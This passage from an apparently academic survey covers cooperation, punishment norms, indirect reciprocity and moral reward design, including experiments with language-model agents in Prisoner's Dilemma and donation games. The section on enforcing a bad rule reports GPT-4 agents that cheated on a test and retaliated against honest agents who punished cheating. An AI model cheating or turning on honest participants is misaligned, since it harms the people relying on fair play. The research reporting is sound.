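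This explains why, counterintuitively, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10. If everyone punishes every defection they see, a defector who gains 3 while each other player loses 1 starts 4 points ahead. She expects to lose 171S to punishment, while each of the others expects to lose 2S by punishing her, so she stays ahead only if 4 is greater than 169S, or S is below about 0.024. With a gain of 10, the limit rises to about 0.065. Ben does better to ignore a defection when S is below 2/162, or about 0.012. This range includes half of the defections worth committing when the gain is 3, but only a fifth when it is 10. The larger gain keeps players defecting often enough, and visibly enough, to sustain punishment.

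Other changes helped the norm to collapse. With a tenth of Axelrod's mutation rate, it collapsed much sooner because vengefulness had longer to drift between outbreaks of defection. It also collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten the points a player lost by punishing a non-punisher and the points the non-punisher lost. They consider the smaller losses more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who failed to complain about him. In Axelrod's version, a player could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. The norm was also almost certain to fail eventually when random pairs of players competed for each place in the next generation.

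Axelrod's claim that metanorms can prevent defection holds for a while and under some conditions. A million generations is a long time for any human institution, so the slow collapse under his own settings may matter little in practice. The fast collapse under milder punishments is a more serious problem for his claim, because he had no particular reason to choose the harsher ones. However, both models assume that punishers gain nothing from punishing, and Galan and Izquierdo mention research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. If the enjoyment were worth more than 2 points, the second dilemma would disappear without any metanorm.

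### Language models as punishers

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment among agents running on Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. The agents met in two groups of four at a café and a pub, having agreed to split the bill equally. Each could order a budget meal, which counted as cooperating, or a more expensive one that the others would help pay for. They could then scold one another, which left both agents worse off.

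The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies from a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Easy-going cooperators always ordered the budget meal and never punished. Punishers also cooperated, and they punished defectors. Moralists punished defectors, agents that failed to punish defectors, and agents that failed to punish those non-punishers. Reluctant cooperators defected until another agent punished them, then cooperated from then on.

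After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying was 73% if the other agent was 1 point ahead and 95% if it was 3 points ahead. The researchers ran six ten-meal simulations, one for each combination of two starting populations and three settings for the cost of punishment.

| Points lost by the punished agent and by the punisher | Starting with two reluctant cooperators | Starting with three reluctant cooperators |
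|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 and 1 | Moralists and punishers remained | Only moralists remained |
| 6 and 1 | Only moralists remained | Moralists and punishers remained |

Punishment worked only when the researchers set the size of the penalty. When the model set it, the penalties were apparently too light to outweigh the gain from defecting. The difference between the two lower rows probably means little, because each cell shows a single run and the copying was partly random.

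The agents followed their assigned strategies in every choice of meal and almost always punished as instructed. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a language model can carry out a norm written in plain English. It gives little evidence about whether a model would choose to punish, because the prompt included instructions on punishment and a formula determined which strategies spread.

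Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let each agent write its own strategy in one sentence. The higher-scoring half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that when these agents could spend resources to punish others, those based on Anthropic's Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those based on Google's Gemini punished too much and lost resources. The experimenters had told the agents to maximise their own units, so the difference may reflect how well each model used punishment to gain units rather than how much it objected to defection.

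### Helping someone who can't repay

A player can also discourage defection by withholding help, which saves her a cost instead of adding one. Researchers usually study this with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give another player a benefit b, where b is greater than c. If two players decide at the same time whether to help each other, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column helps | Column refuses |
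|---|---|---|
| **Row helps** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Row refuses** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Here T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Since b > b − c > 0 > −c, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, each 1 less than in the standard matrix. Bill and Rose's exchange of caps was a donation game of this kind.

In studies of reputation, usually only one of the two players has a chance to help, and the pair may never meet again. Tit for tat doesn't work here because the recipient can't repay the donor. But someone else may see the donor help, and the good reputation he earns may lead a third person to help him later. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

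Whether reputation can sustain helping depends on how well news travels. Suppose a donor will need help once before anyone judges him again, and other people help only those they know to be in good standing. Helping now lowers his payoff by c, and being helped later raises it by b. If there is a probability q that the person he later asks will have heard that he helped, his expected return is qb. Helping therefore raises his expected payoff when q is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

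### Four ways to judge a refusal

In these models, a social norm is the rule observers use to decide who is in good standing. It lists whether a donor becomes good or bad after each action towards each kind of recipient. Under all four norms below, a donor who helps a recipient in good standing becomes good, and one who refuses becomes bad. The norms differ when the recipient is in bad standing.

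Suppose Carl refuses to help Dora, who is in good standing, so everyone now regards Carl as bad. Carl then asks Ed for help. Ed is in good standing, and the next person he meets will help him only if he still is. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ed's points over the two encounters depend on the norm.

| Norm | Ed's standing if he refuses Carl | Ed's standing if he helps Carl | Points if he refuses | Points if he helps |
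|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | 0 | 2 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 3 | 2 |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | 3 | −1 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0 | −1 |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on what he did, so Ed loses his good reputation if he refuses to help Carl, even though Carl has defected. Ed does better to help, which leaves Carl's defection unpunished. If Ed refuses anyway, the next person to refuse Ed loses her good reputation too, and a single defection can spread bad standing through the population. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ed can refuse Carl without harming his own reputation. Under stern judging, he also loses his good reputation if he helps. Under shunning, he loses it whatever he does, merely because he met Carl.

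A more detailed table also takes the donor's own standing into account, so it has eight entries, one for each combination of the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and the donor's action. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all such norms in the 2000s and found eight that sustained cooperation especially well, now known as the leading eight. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the eight agree on five entries. Helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's standing, which settles four entries. The fifth is Ed's case, where a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Each of the other three entries can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The eight include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

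*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared the four simpler norms in a simulated population of 100. Players always helped, never helped, or helped only those in good standing, and they tended to copy whoever scored more. With b five times c and a 1% error rate, players helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

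That ranking depends on everyone sharing the same opinion of each person. If people keep their own records, stern judging fails badly because each disagreement produces more. Suppose Ed thinks Carl is bad and refuses him, but Fay missed Carl's offence and still thinks he is good. Fay will judge Ed bad for refusing a good man and refuse him in turn, and someone who thinks well of Ed will then condemn her. Image scoring avoids this because observers ignore the recipient's standing, so a wrong opinion of it cannot mislead them. In the simulations with private opinions, a norm close to stern judging led to almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still supported a moderate amount.

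### Language models as judges

Pires and colleagues ran these simulations because people increasingly ask language models for advice about how others have behaved. They gave 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and the models had to call the donor good or bad.

Almost all of the models rated helping good people as good and refusing them as bad. For recipients in bad standing, most rated helping as good but differed on refusing, which put them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. If a whole population adopted one model's verdicts and reputations were public, most of the models would support cooperation in half to three quarters of encounters.

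The researchers also told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. The models moved towards image scoring and condemned refusals more often. When reputations are public, this would reduce cooperation, because agents could no longer refuse defectors without harming their own reputations. It would increase cooperation only where opinions are private. The models responded to the word "cooperation" by approving of cooperative acts, without accounting for how their approval would affect later behaviour.

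Wei and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a harder game with three players. Each player can contribute 1 point to a common pool, which grows by a factor R and is then shared equally. A player now faces two others, who may be both good, both bad, or one of each. The researchers searched all 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy and found 128 that kept cooperation high even when the gain from it was small. All 128 share a rule the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both of the others are good, and a good player should be free to withhold when exactly one is bad.

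Players need to withhold help when even one of the other two has a bad reputation. Defectors are rare when they first appear in a cooperative population, so a group hardly ever contains two of them. If players withheld help only when both of the others were bad, a lone defector would keep collecting from the pool and multiply. The stricter rule is risky in 12 of the 128 combinations, where a player with a bad reputation finds it so hard to recover that a population with too few good reputations can end up with almost none.

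The researchers tested the two language models by describing a player's action and everyone's standing, then asking whether the action was acceptable. Each model judged each of the 12 cases 50 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the facts of the game. The second added the features common to the leading eight, and the third explained that the aim was to find rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding.

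With the basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring. They approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of who was in the group. With either longer prompt, they approved of withholding more often, mainly when both other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved of withholding in only a minority of cases. In theory, a population that relied on their judgement could not keep out players who always defect.

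The wording may account for part of this. The researchers called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but one prompt described X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden to enable a shared outcome, which already sounds admirable. There is also a moral case for the models' answers, because withholding from a group with one bad member hurts the good member just as much. If R is 2, both lose the two thirds of a point that each contribution gives every player. A judge who disapproves of this may be bad at protecting cooperation in the long run, but she takes into account the harm to the innocent player, which the norm ignores.

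Other evidence suggests that language models are too harsh rather than too lenient. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues asked 871 people how observers would react to 450 everyday breaches of norms, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. People expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, overpredicted gossip and confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip to direct confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

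The two findings are more consistent than they seem, because a judge who uses image scoring is lenient towards anyone who helps and harsh towards anyone who refuses, even for a good reason. In both studies the models reacted strongly to the act and gave too little weight to who was involved and what their relationship was.

### Enforcing a bad rule

Punishment can keep up a harmful rule as easily as a useful one. The norms game could be changed so that a player who breaks the rule *gives* each of the others 1 point. If the others punish every breach they see, she still expects to lose 171S points for a gain of 3, so she obeys unless S is tiny. With the metanorm, the others still punish her to avoid punishment themselves, although they would all be better off if she broke the rule. Boyd and Richerson made the general point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution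 of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) reports an experiment with seven agents based on GPT-4. Each agent could take a test honestly, which earned 50 points on average, or cheat and earn about 30 more. The agents then discussed the scores and could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. When the prompts made all the agents bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of the ten runs, and the agents turned on those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that punishing cheats disrupts order when everyone cheats. In two other runs, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent who had punished another cheat. Nobody had instructed the agents to protect cheating, but they developed a metanorm that worked against honest agents.

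Reputation can also uphold a norm regardless of whether it is fair. The words "good" and "bad" in these models are only labels, and Wei and colleagues point out that swapping them throughout a norm and its matching strategy leaves the behaviour the same, apart from the effect of errors. Suppose a village treats one family as bad whatever they do. Under stern judging, a neighbour who helps them loses her good name. In Ed's position she would end up with −1 point for helping and 3 for refusing, so she has a strong reason to refuse even if she thinks the family has done nothing wrong. Under simple standing she would keep her good name and lose only the 1 point that helping costs.

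A shared judge could introduce such a label without anyone intending it. Pires and colleagues found that the verdicts of nearly all 21 models varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. Neighbours who form their own opinions may disagree with one person's prejudice, but if they all consult the same model, they will share its prejudice, and a neighbour who ignores it may lose her standing with everyone at once.

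## Learning agents with moral rewards

Punishment and a bad reputation come from other agents, but a designer can also build a penalty for doing wrong, or a reward for doing right, into the score that an agent learns to increase. Tennant and colleagues did this with small learning programs. They based each program's reward on a tradition in moral philosophy and had it play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against selfish and moral learners. Kuipers's robot and Bicchieri's norm follower know from the start which move has the higher utility, but a learning program has to learn this by trial and error, so its behaviour depends on its training as well as its reward.

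### How the programs learn

The programs use a standard method called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one value for each move in each situation, where the situation is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible moves, so the table has eight values. Each value is the learner's estimate of the total reward it will get from that move onwards, with later rounds counting for less.

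After every round, the learner corrects the value of the move it has just made:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the move, r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best move available next. The learner multiplies that value by the discount factor γ, which is 0.9, and adds the reward it received. It then moves its old estimate 1% of the way towards this total, because the learning rate α is 0.01.

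All values start at zero. If a selfish learner earns 4 points with its first defection, the value of that move rises to 0.04. If both players kept cooperating forever, at 3 points a round, the value of cooperating would approach 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30.

Both players began by choosing entirely at random, because a learner that always picked the move with the highest estimated value might never find a better one. The share of random moves fell steadily to zero over the 10,000 rounds of a run. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times and compared the players' behavior at the end.

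### Five moral rewards

The selfish learner's reward is its own payoff. The other five learners receive a moral reward instead. In the table, x is the learner's payoff and y is its partner's.

| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | x |
| Utilitarian | x + y |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between x and y divided by their sum |
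| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus 1/2 for cooperating |

The utilitarian reward represents Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action produces the greatest total benefit. The deontological reward represents Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. The equality and kindness rewards each represent a single virtue, in the tradition of Aristotle, and the mixed learner combines them.

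Each learner faces a different game when these rewards replace the payoffs. The next table omits the deontological learner because that learner's reward depends on the previous round.

| Learner | Both cooperate | Learner is exploited | Learner exploits | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
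| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian learner gets 6 rather than 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 5 rather than 4 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is always better with these payoffs. If S were −1 instead of 1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but exploitation would produce a total of 3 points and mutual defection 4, so a utilitarian would do better to defect against a defector.

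The kindness reward resembles Kuipers's bonus for cooperating, except that it doesn't have to outweigh any prison sentences. The mixed learner also does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If equality made up more than five eighths of its reward, however, it would do better to defect against a defector.

The equality learner is in a coordination game. It gets a reward of 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, so its reward doesn't favour cooperation, even though each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and only 2 when both defect.

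None of these moral learners is in a Prisoner's Dilemma by Binmore's standard, because none of them gains by exploiting a cooperator. The experiment tests whether each one learns to do what its reward favours, and what happens when it plays a partner with a different reward.

### What they learned to do

The selfish learner learned to defect against everyone. It ended in mutual defection with other selfish learners and with equality learners, and it exploited the other four moral learners in every run. By the end, it earned 4 points a round against those four, while they earned 1. The four always cooperated with each other.

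Tennant and colleagues conclude that utilitarian and norm-based rewards produce learners that cooperate but are easy to exploit. This follows directly for the utilitarian and kindness learners, which get a higher reward for cooperating than for defecting, even against a constant defector. The deontological learner differs because its norm, conditional cooperation, allows it to defect against a defector.

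Cooperating never brings the deontological learner a penalty, and neither does defecting after the partner has defected, so the update rule keeps the values of both at exactly zero. The reward gives the learner no reason to prefer either move in that case, and the program's tie-breaking rule must have chosen cooperation. With another tie-breaking rule, the same moral reward could have produced a learner that retaliates.

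The equality learner was the least cooperative of the moral learners. It exploited the four cooperative ones in 15–20% of runs, and two equality learners ended in mutual defection half the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, and report that in longer runs the equality learner gradually came to cooperate fully. Slow learning explains the exploitation well, since the equality learner gets 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and only 0.4 for exploiting one. It explains the mutual defection less well, because two equality learners that always defect already get the highest reward they can, so they have no incentive to change however long they train.

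The researchers used the same moral rewards in the Volunteer's Dilemma, their name for Chicken (T = 5, R = 4, S = 2, P = 1), and in the Stag Hunt (R = 5, T = 4, P = 2, S = 1).

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | Both always defected | Both cooperated in 21% of runs | Both defected in 36% of runs |
| Selfish learner with one of the four cooperative learners | Selfish learner exploited in every run | Exploited in 56–57%, cooperated in most of the rest | Cooperated in over 55%, exploited in up to 43% |
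| Two equality learners | Both defected in 50% | Both defected in 40% | Both defected in 48% |

Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish learner's greater cooperation to the missing motives, since the Volunteer's Dilemma removes fear and the Stag Hunt removes greed. The middle row gives reason to doubt this explanation. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish player earns 5 points rather than 4 by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. The learner found the better move in only slightly more than half the runs of each game.

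The random play at the start of training is probably responsible. Against a partner that moves at random, both moves average 3 points in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so early experience favours neither. Because all payoffs are positive and all values start at zero, whichever move the learner happens to try more often soon has the higher value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a random partner averages 3 points and cooperating averages 2, so early experience favours defection for every selfish learner. The exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a firm result, but much of the cooperation in the other two games may be luck.

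### Why two selfish learners missed a better outcome

Two selfish learners could each have earned 3 points a round instead of 2 by cooperating with each other. With these payoffs, Grim makes cooperation an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 1/2, and theirs was 0.9. A learner that remembers one round can play a version of Grim by cooperating only after mutual cooperation.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse how learners miss such an equilibrium. They study a Q-learner that remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself. Only three strategies are stable for it: constant defection, Grim and Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. The strategy the learner settles on depends on how its training begins.

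Bertrand and colleagues prove that a learner can move from constant defection to Pavlov if its starting values are optimistic enough. Mutual defection then yields less than the learner expects, so it tries another move. With the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating after mutual defection would need a starting value above 20, and theirs was zero. Bertrand and colleagues also point out that constant defection is the only stable strategy while both players move at random, as Tennant's learners did at first.

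Pavlov could not deter the learners from defecting. Someone who defects against Pavlov gains T − R, loses R − P in one round of mutual defection, and then returns to cooperating. Deterring this requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 in the standard matrix but 1 here, and no discount factor can exceed 1. This left Grim, which is hard to find by trial and error because, after any defection, both learners have to try cooperating in the same round to resume cooperation.

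Selfish learners therefore defect partly because of how researchers train them. Defection is also not always harmful, since sellers can cooperate to keep prices high. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors had adopted it.

### When learners choose their partners

A learner that everyone exploits might be better off if it could avoid exploiters. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let 16 learners choose their partners. There were nine types: the selfish learner, four of the moral ones (all but the mixed learner) and their four antisocial opposites, such as an aggressive learner that gets a reward of 5 for every defection. Each population had eight learners of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000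 episodes, every learner saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round with the standard payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0).

Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where utilitarian or kindness learners were in the majority. Deontological learners cooperated almost all the time, but where they were in the majority the overall rate was about 60%, because they mostly picked partners that always defected. These partners exploited them, and deontological learners earned fewer points than any other type.

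This is a rational response to their reward. The learners made 5% of their moves at random, so they defected about 2.5% of the time even when they meant to cooperate. If the partner had just cooperated, each such slip brought a deontological learner a penalty of 5, an average of 0.125 per game. Defecting against a partner that had just defected carried no penalty. The safest way to obey the norm was therefore to deal only with partners to whom it did not apply. Being exploited did not reduce these learners' reward, because their own points were not part of it.

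Equality learners again fell short of full cooperation. This time Tennant and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the game itself, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give the players equal payoffs. In the population where these learners were the majority, the two outcomes contributed about equally to the equality it achieved. Yet selfish learners cooperated most in this population, nearly 40% of the time, compared with about 10% by the end in the population with a utilitarian majority. This is probably because equality learners tend to match their partner's behaviour, so a selfish partner has something to lose by defecting, whereas utilitarians cooperate with anyone.

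An experiment in 2020 found that partner choice can make even purely selfish learners cooperate, because players prefer cooperative partners and leave defectors out. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves a similar result for another learning method, under two rules for choosing partners. The proof requires enough variation in the population, because partner choice has no effect when all learners behave alike. In the mixed populations of 2024, the pressure to cooperate was weaker because the deontological learners sought out defectors.

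### Fairness and guilt as rewards

The equality learner's main fault is easy to repair. Behavioural economists usually treat a dislike of inequality as an addition to a person's own payoff, not as a replacement for it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train agents with a reward of this type, which for one round between two players is

x − e × (how far the agent is behind) − g × (how far it is ahead).

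With the payoffs of the 2023 experiment, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, mutual defection 2, and exploiting a cooperator 4 − 3g. When g is above 1/3, the agent prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, as it does for Bicchieri's norm follower.

To apply such a reward, an agent has to know how well the others are doing. In a simulation the programmer can tell it, but a self-driving car cannot access the objectives of a rival manufacturer's car. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what happened to it, then use the same predictions to judge how well others were doing. They tested this in games played in space and time, such as one where agents must clean a river before apples grow. In the river game, agents that disliked inequality and used these predictions produced more than agents that saw the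 others' true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In a game about leaving enough apples to regrow, seeing the true rewards gave a higher total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

An agent using this method treats others as it would want to be treated in their place. Like the Golden Rule, the method works best when everyone wants the same things. When their rewards differ, the agent still estimates what it would have gained in the other's position.

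Designers usually pick the weights e and g by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one of them. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. They measured guilt as the extra drop in a person's happiness when a partner did badly because of that person's choice, compared with when the partner had made the choice. They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery, where an agent that gambled lost 1.118 points for each point its partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average.

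These agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the 48% rate among people in the study. The rate was 10% for agents without guilt, 15% for agents with a guilt weight of 0.5, and 40% for agents with a guilt weight of 1.

The match does not establish that the estimate from human feelings was the right size for the guilt penalty. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are about as consistent with no guilt, and Mehta and Shah acknowledge this when they call it a starting assumption. The units also differ, since the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, but in training it multiplies points of payoff. Each setting also had only one training run. The experiment does show that a guilt penalty makes an agent more careful with its partner's money, and that the size of the penalty matters a great deal.

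### Bentham, Kant and Aristotle in one line

Tennant and colleagues say that their learners implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems". This simplification loses more of some theories than of others.

Of the moral rewards, the utilitarian one is closest to the theory it is based on. It is the sum of both players' points, regardless of who gets them, so exploiting and being exploited are both worth 5. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to this indifference to who benefits. But the sum includes only the two players. A utilitarian setting petrol prices would also have to count the customers, and then high prices might no longer be the moral choice.

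The deontological reward is much further from Kant. Conditional cooperation is a norm that economists have observed in people's behaviour, and a Kantian would need a further argument that it is a duty. A penalty is also a poor model of duty. For Kant, an action has moral worth when a person does it because it is right, while the learner avoids defecting because of a penalty of 5. The learners of 2024 kept breaches low by choosing partners they had no duty to cooperate with, which avoids penalties but is hard to describe as respect for other people.

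For Aristotle, a virtue lies between two extremes, and generosity without limit is a fault. The kindness learner gets the same reward of 5 for cooperating with a friend as for cooperating with someone who exploits it every time, so its reward sets no limit on generosity. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that a virtue is a stable disposition that lasts when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They propose to test for this stability by swapping an agent's partners or reversing its incentives after training.

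The kindness learner might do well on part of that test, since it learned to cooperate with every partner in all three games. But its reward ignored the payoffs, so changing them could not have tempted it to defect. A virtuous person would notice that the stakes had changed and sometimes act differently. An agent that considers only kindness can easily remain stable, so Ghasemi and Crowley's test would have to be combined with some test of judgement.

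Ghasemi and Crowley also object that a single reward compresses many moral considerations into one number and hides the trade-offs between them. The mixed learner, for example, gave equal weight to equality and kindness but behaved almost exactly like the kindness learner, so half of its moral reward made no visible difference. They would prefer to keep a separate score for each value, so that a designer can see what an agent gives up. They offer a research plan without results, and they concede that every such method may have to reduce the scores to one number before the agent can choose.

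Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of reasons. If you pass a drowning child on the way to a dinner you promised to have with a friend, you should save the child, but your promise still counts, so you owe your friend an apology. In a single reward, the promise and the rescue become amounts that cancel out, and nothing remains to explain the apology. An agent trained on such a reward can justify its actions only by saying that they maximised it.

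The three games could not have revealed the learners' different reasons for acting. The utilitarian learner added up points, the deontological learner avoided a penalty, and the kindness and mixed learners collected a bonus, but all four behaved in practically the same way in every game. To tell them apart, a researcher would need cases where the theories lead to different actions, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the sucker's payoff is low enough that the utilitarian learner defects against a defector while the kindness learner still cooperates.

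Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that morality and self-interest are separate standards that can conflict, and that it is natural to represent them with two separate reward functions. Each of the 2023 learners had only one, so the selfish learner had no moral reason to cooperate, and four of the five moral learners had no selfish reason to defect. The fifth, the utilitarian, counted its own points, but only as half of a total that cooperation always raised. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral rewards as a next step, partly because they hope such learners would be harder to exploit. Researchers who fine-tune language models with moral rewards must also choose whether to include selfish ones.

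## Language models trained on the game

After their experiments with Q-learners, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used moral rewards to train Google's language model Gemma 2. They chose a small version, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because many agents will have to run on cheap devices. They also tried the combination of selfish and moral rewards that they had proposed as a next step.

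### Four rewards for a small model

In each round, the model read the standard matrix and both players' previous moves, then answered "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect. The researchers avoided the game's usual vocabulary so that the model could not repeat what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reinforcement learning then made answers that earned a high reward more likely. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two action names.

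Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each starting from random previous moves. The model played five rounds per episode against tit for tat, or three against another model that was also learning. The researchers trained each version five times.

| Reward | What the model received | What it learned against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep the norm almost always, and to cooperate in general |
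| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for the same breach | To cooperate about half the time while avoiding breaches |

The results were similar when two models learned together, although the utilitarian and mixed models defected slightly more.

The mixed model cooperated half the time, which may be the result of learning the best response to the combined reward. Defecting gains 1 point, but it also brings a 3-point penalty if the partner has just cooperated. The best rule for a single round is therefore to copy the partner's last move, which is tit for tat. If pairs of tit-for-tat players start from random moves, a quarter of the pairs cooperate throughout, a quarter defect throughout and half alternate. On average, players then cooperate half the time, as the mixed model did. If this explanation is right,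 the combined reward produced a model that reciprocates and is hard to exploit, as the researchers had hoped.

Every version of the prompt contained the question of which action would bring the "highest possible score in points", even when the reward was moral. The models trained on moral rewards therefore learned to answer a question about their own score with a move that was rewarded on moral grounds. Against tit for tat, cooperating brings the highest score in the long run. Against a partner who moves at random, cooperating averages 1.5 points and defecting averages 2.5, so advice to cooperate would be bad for a user who wanted the highest score.

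### Why the selfish model defected against tit for tat

Against tit for tat, the best plan over the five rounds of a training episode is to cooperate four times and then defect, which earns 16 points. Always cooperating earns 3 points a round, for a total of 15. Always defecting earns 4 points in the first round but only 1 in each later round, for a total of 8, because tit for tat punishes each defection in the next round. Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit for tat, which it would be in a single-round game but is not over five rounds.

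In a game with no fixed end, the comparison is the same as against Grim, so constant defection is better only when δ, the chance of another round, is below 1/3. The selfish model behaved as if later rounds hardly counted. The reward formulas reward each answer for its own round. If the training did not also credit an answer with the points it brought later, the model was in effect learning a one-shot game.

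*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that rewarded models for their points over whole games. A selfish model learned to cooperate with a fixed partner that played much like tit for tat. A model trained on a selfish reward can therefore learn to cooperate if the training counts later rounds and the partner already reciprocates.

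Counting later rounds is not enough to produce cooperation when both players are still learning. Piche and colleagues also trained selfish models against themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods. Models from several families all ended up playing greedily. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a possible remedy. It reports that learning agents reached cooperation when they trained against a varied pool of opponents, but fell into mutual defection without that variety. Varied opponents gave them a reason to work out whom they were facing.

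The reciprocating partner in Piche's experiment was trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. It pushes a learner towards moves that help the other player if the learner has recently done better than expected, and towards moves that hurt the other player if the learner has done worse. The resulting agents usually cooperated with each other and punished defectors. However, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed on a different family of models.

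Rewarding each model for both players' combined points was simpler, but it let selfish opponents exploit the models. In a game where players had to tell each other how much they valued some coins, models trained with this utilitarian reward earned about 50 points a round with each other. Against selfishly trained models they earned 17.5, while the selfish models earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents did much better than the utilitarian models against selfish opponents, but they also took advantage of the utilitarian models, earning about 45 points while the utilitarian models earned 37. In that respect they resembled Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

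### Unlearning and transfer

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They used the model's own points as its reward for 500 episodes, then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model's priorities change, not that its knowledge is removed. Cooperation rose after the switch but stayed lower than in models trained with moral rewards from the start, perhaps because the moral training was only half as long.

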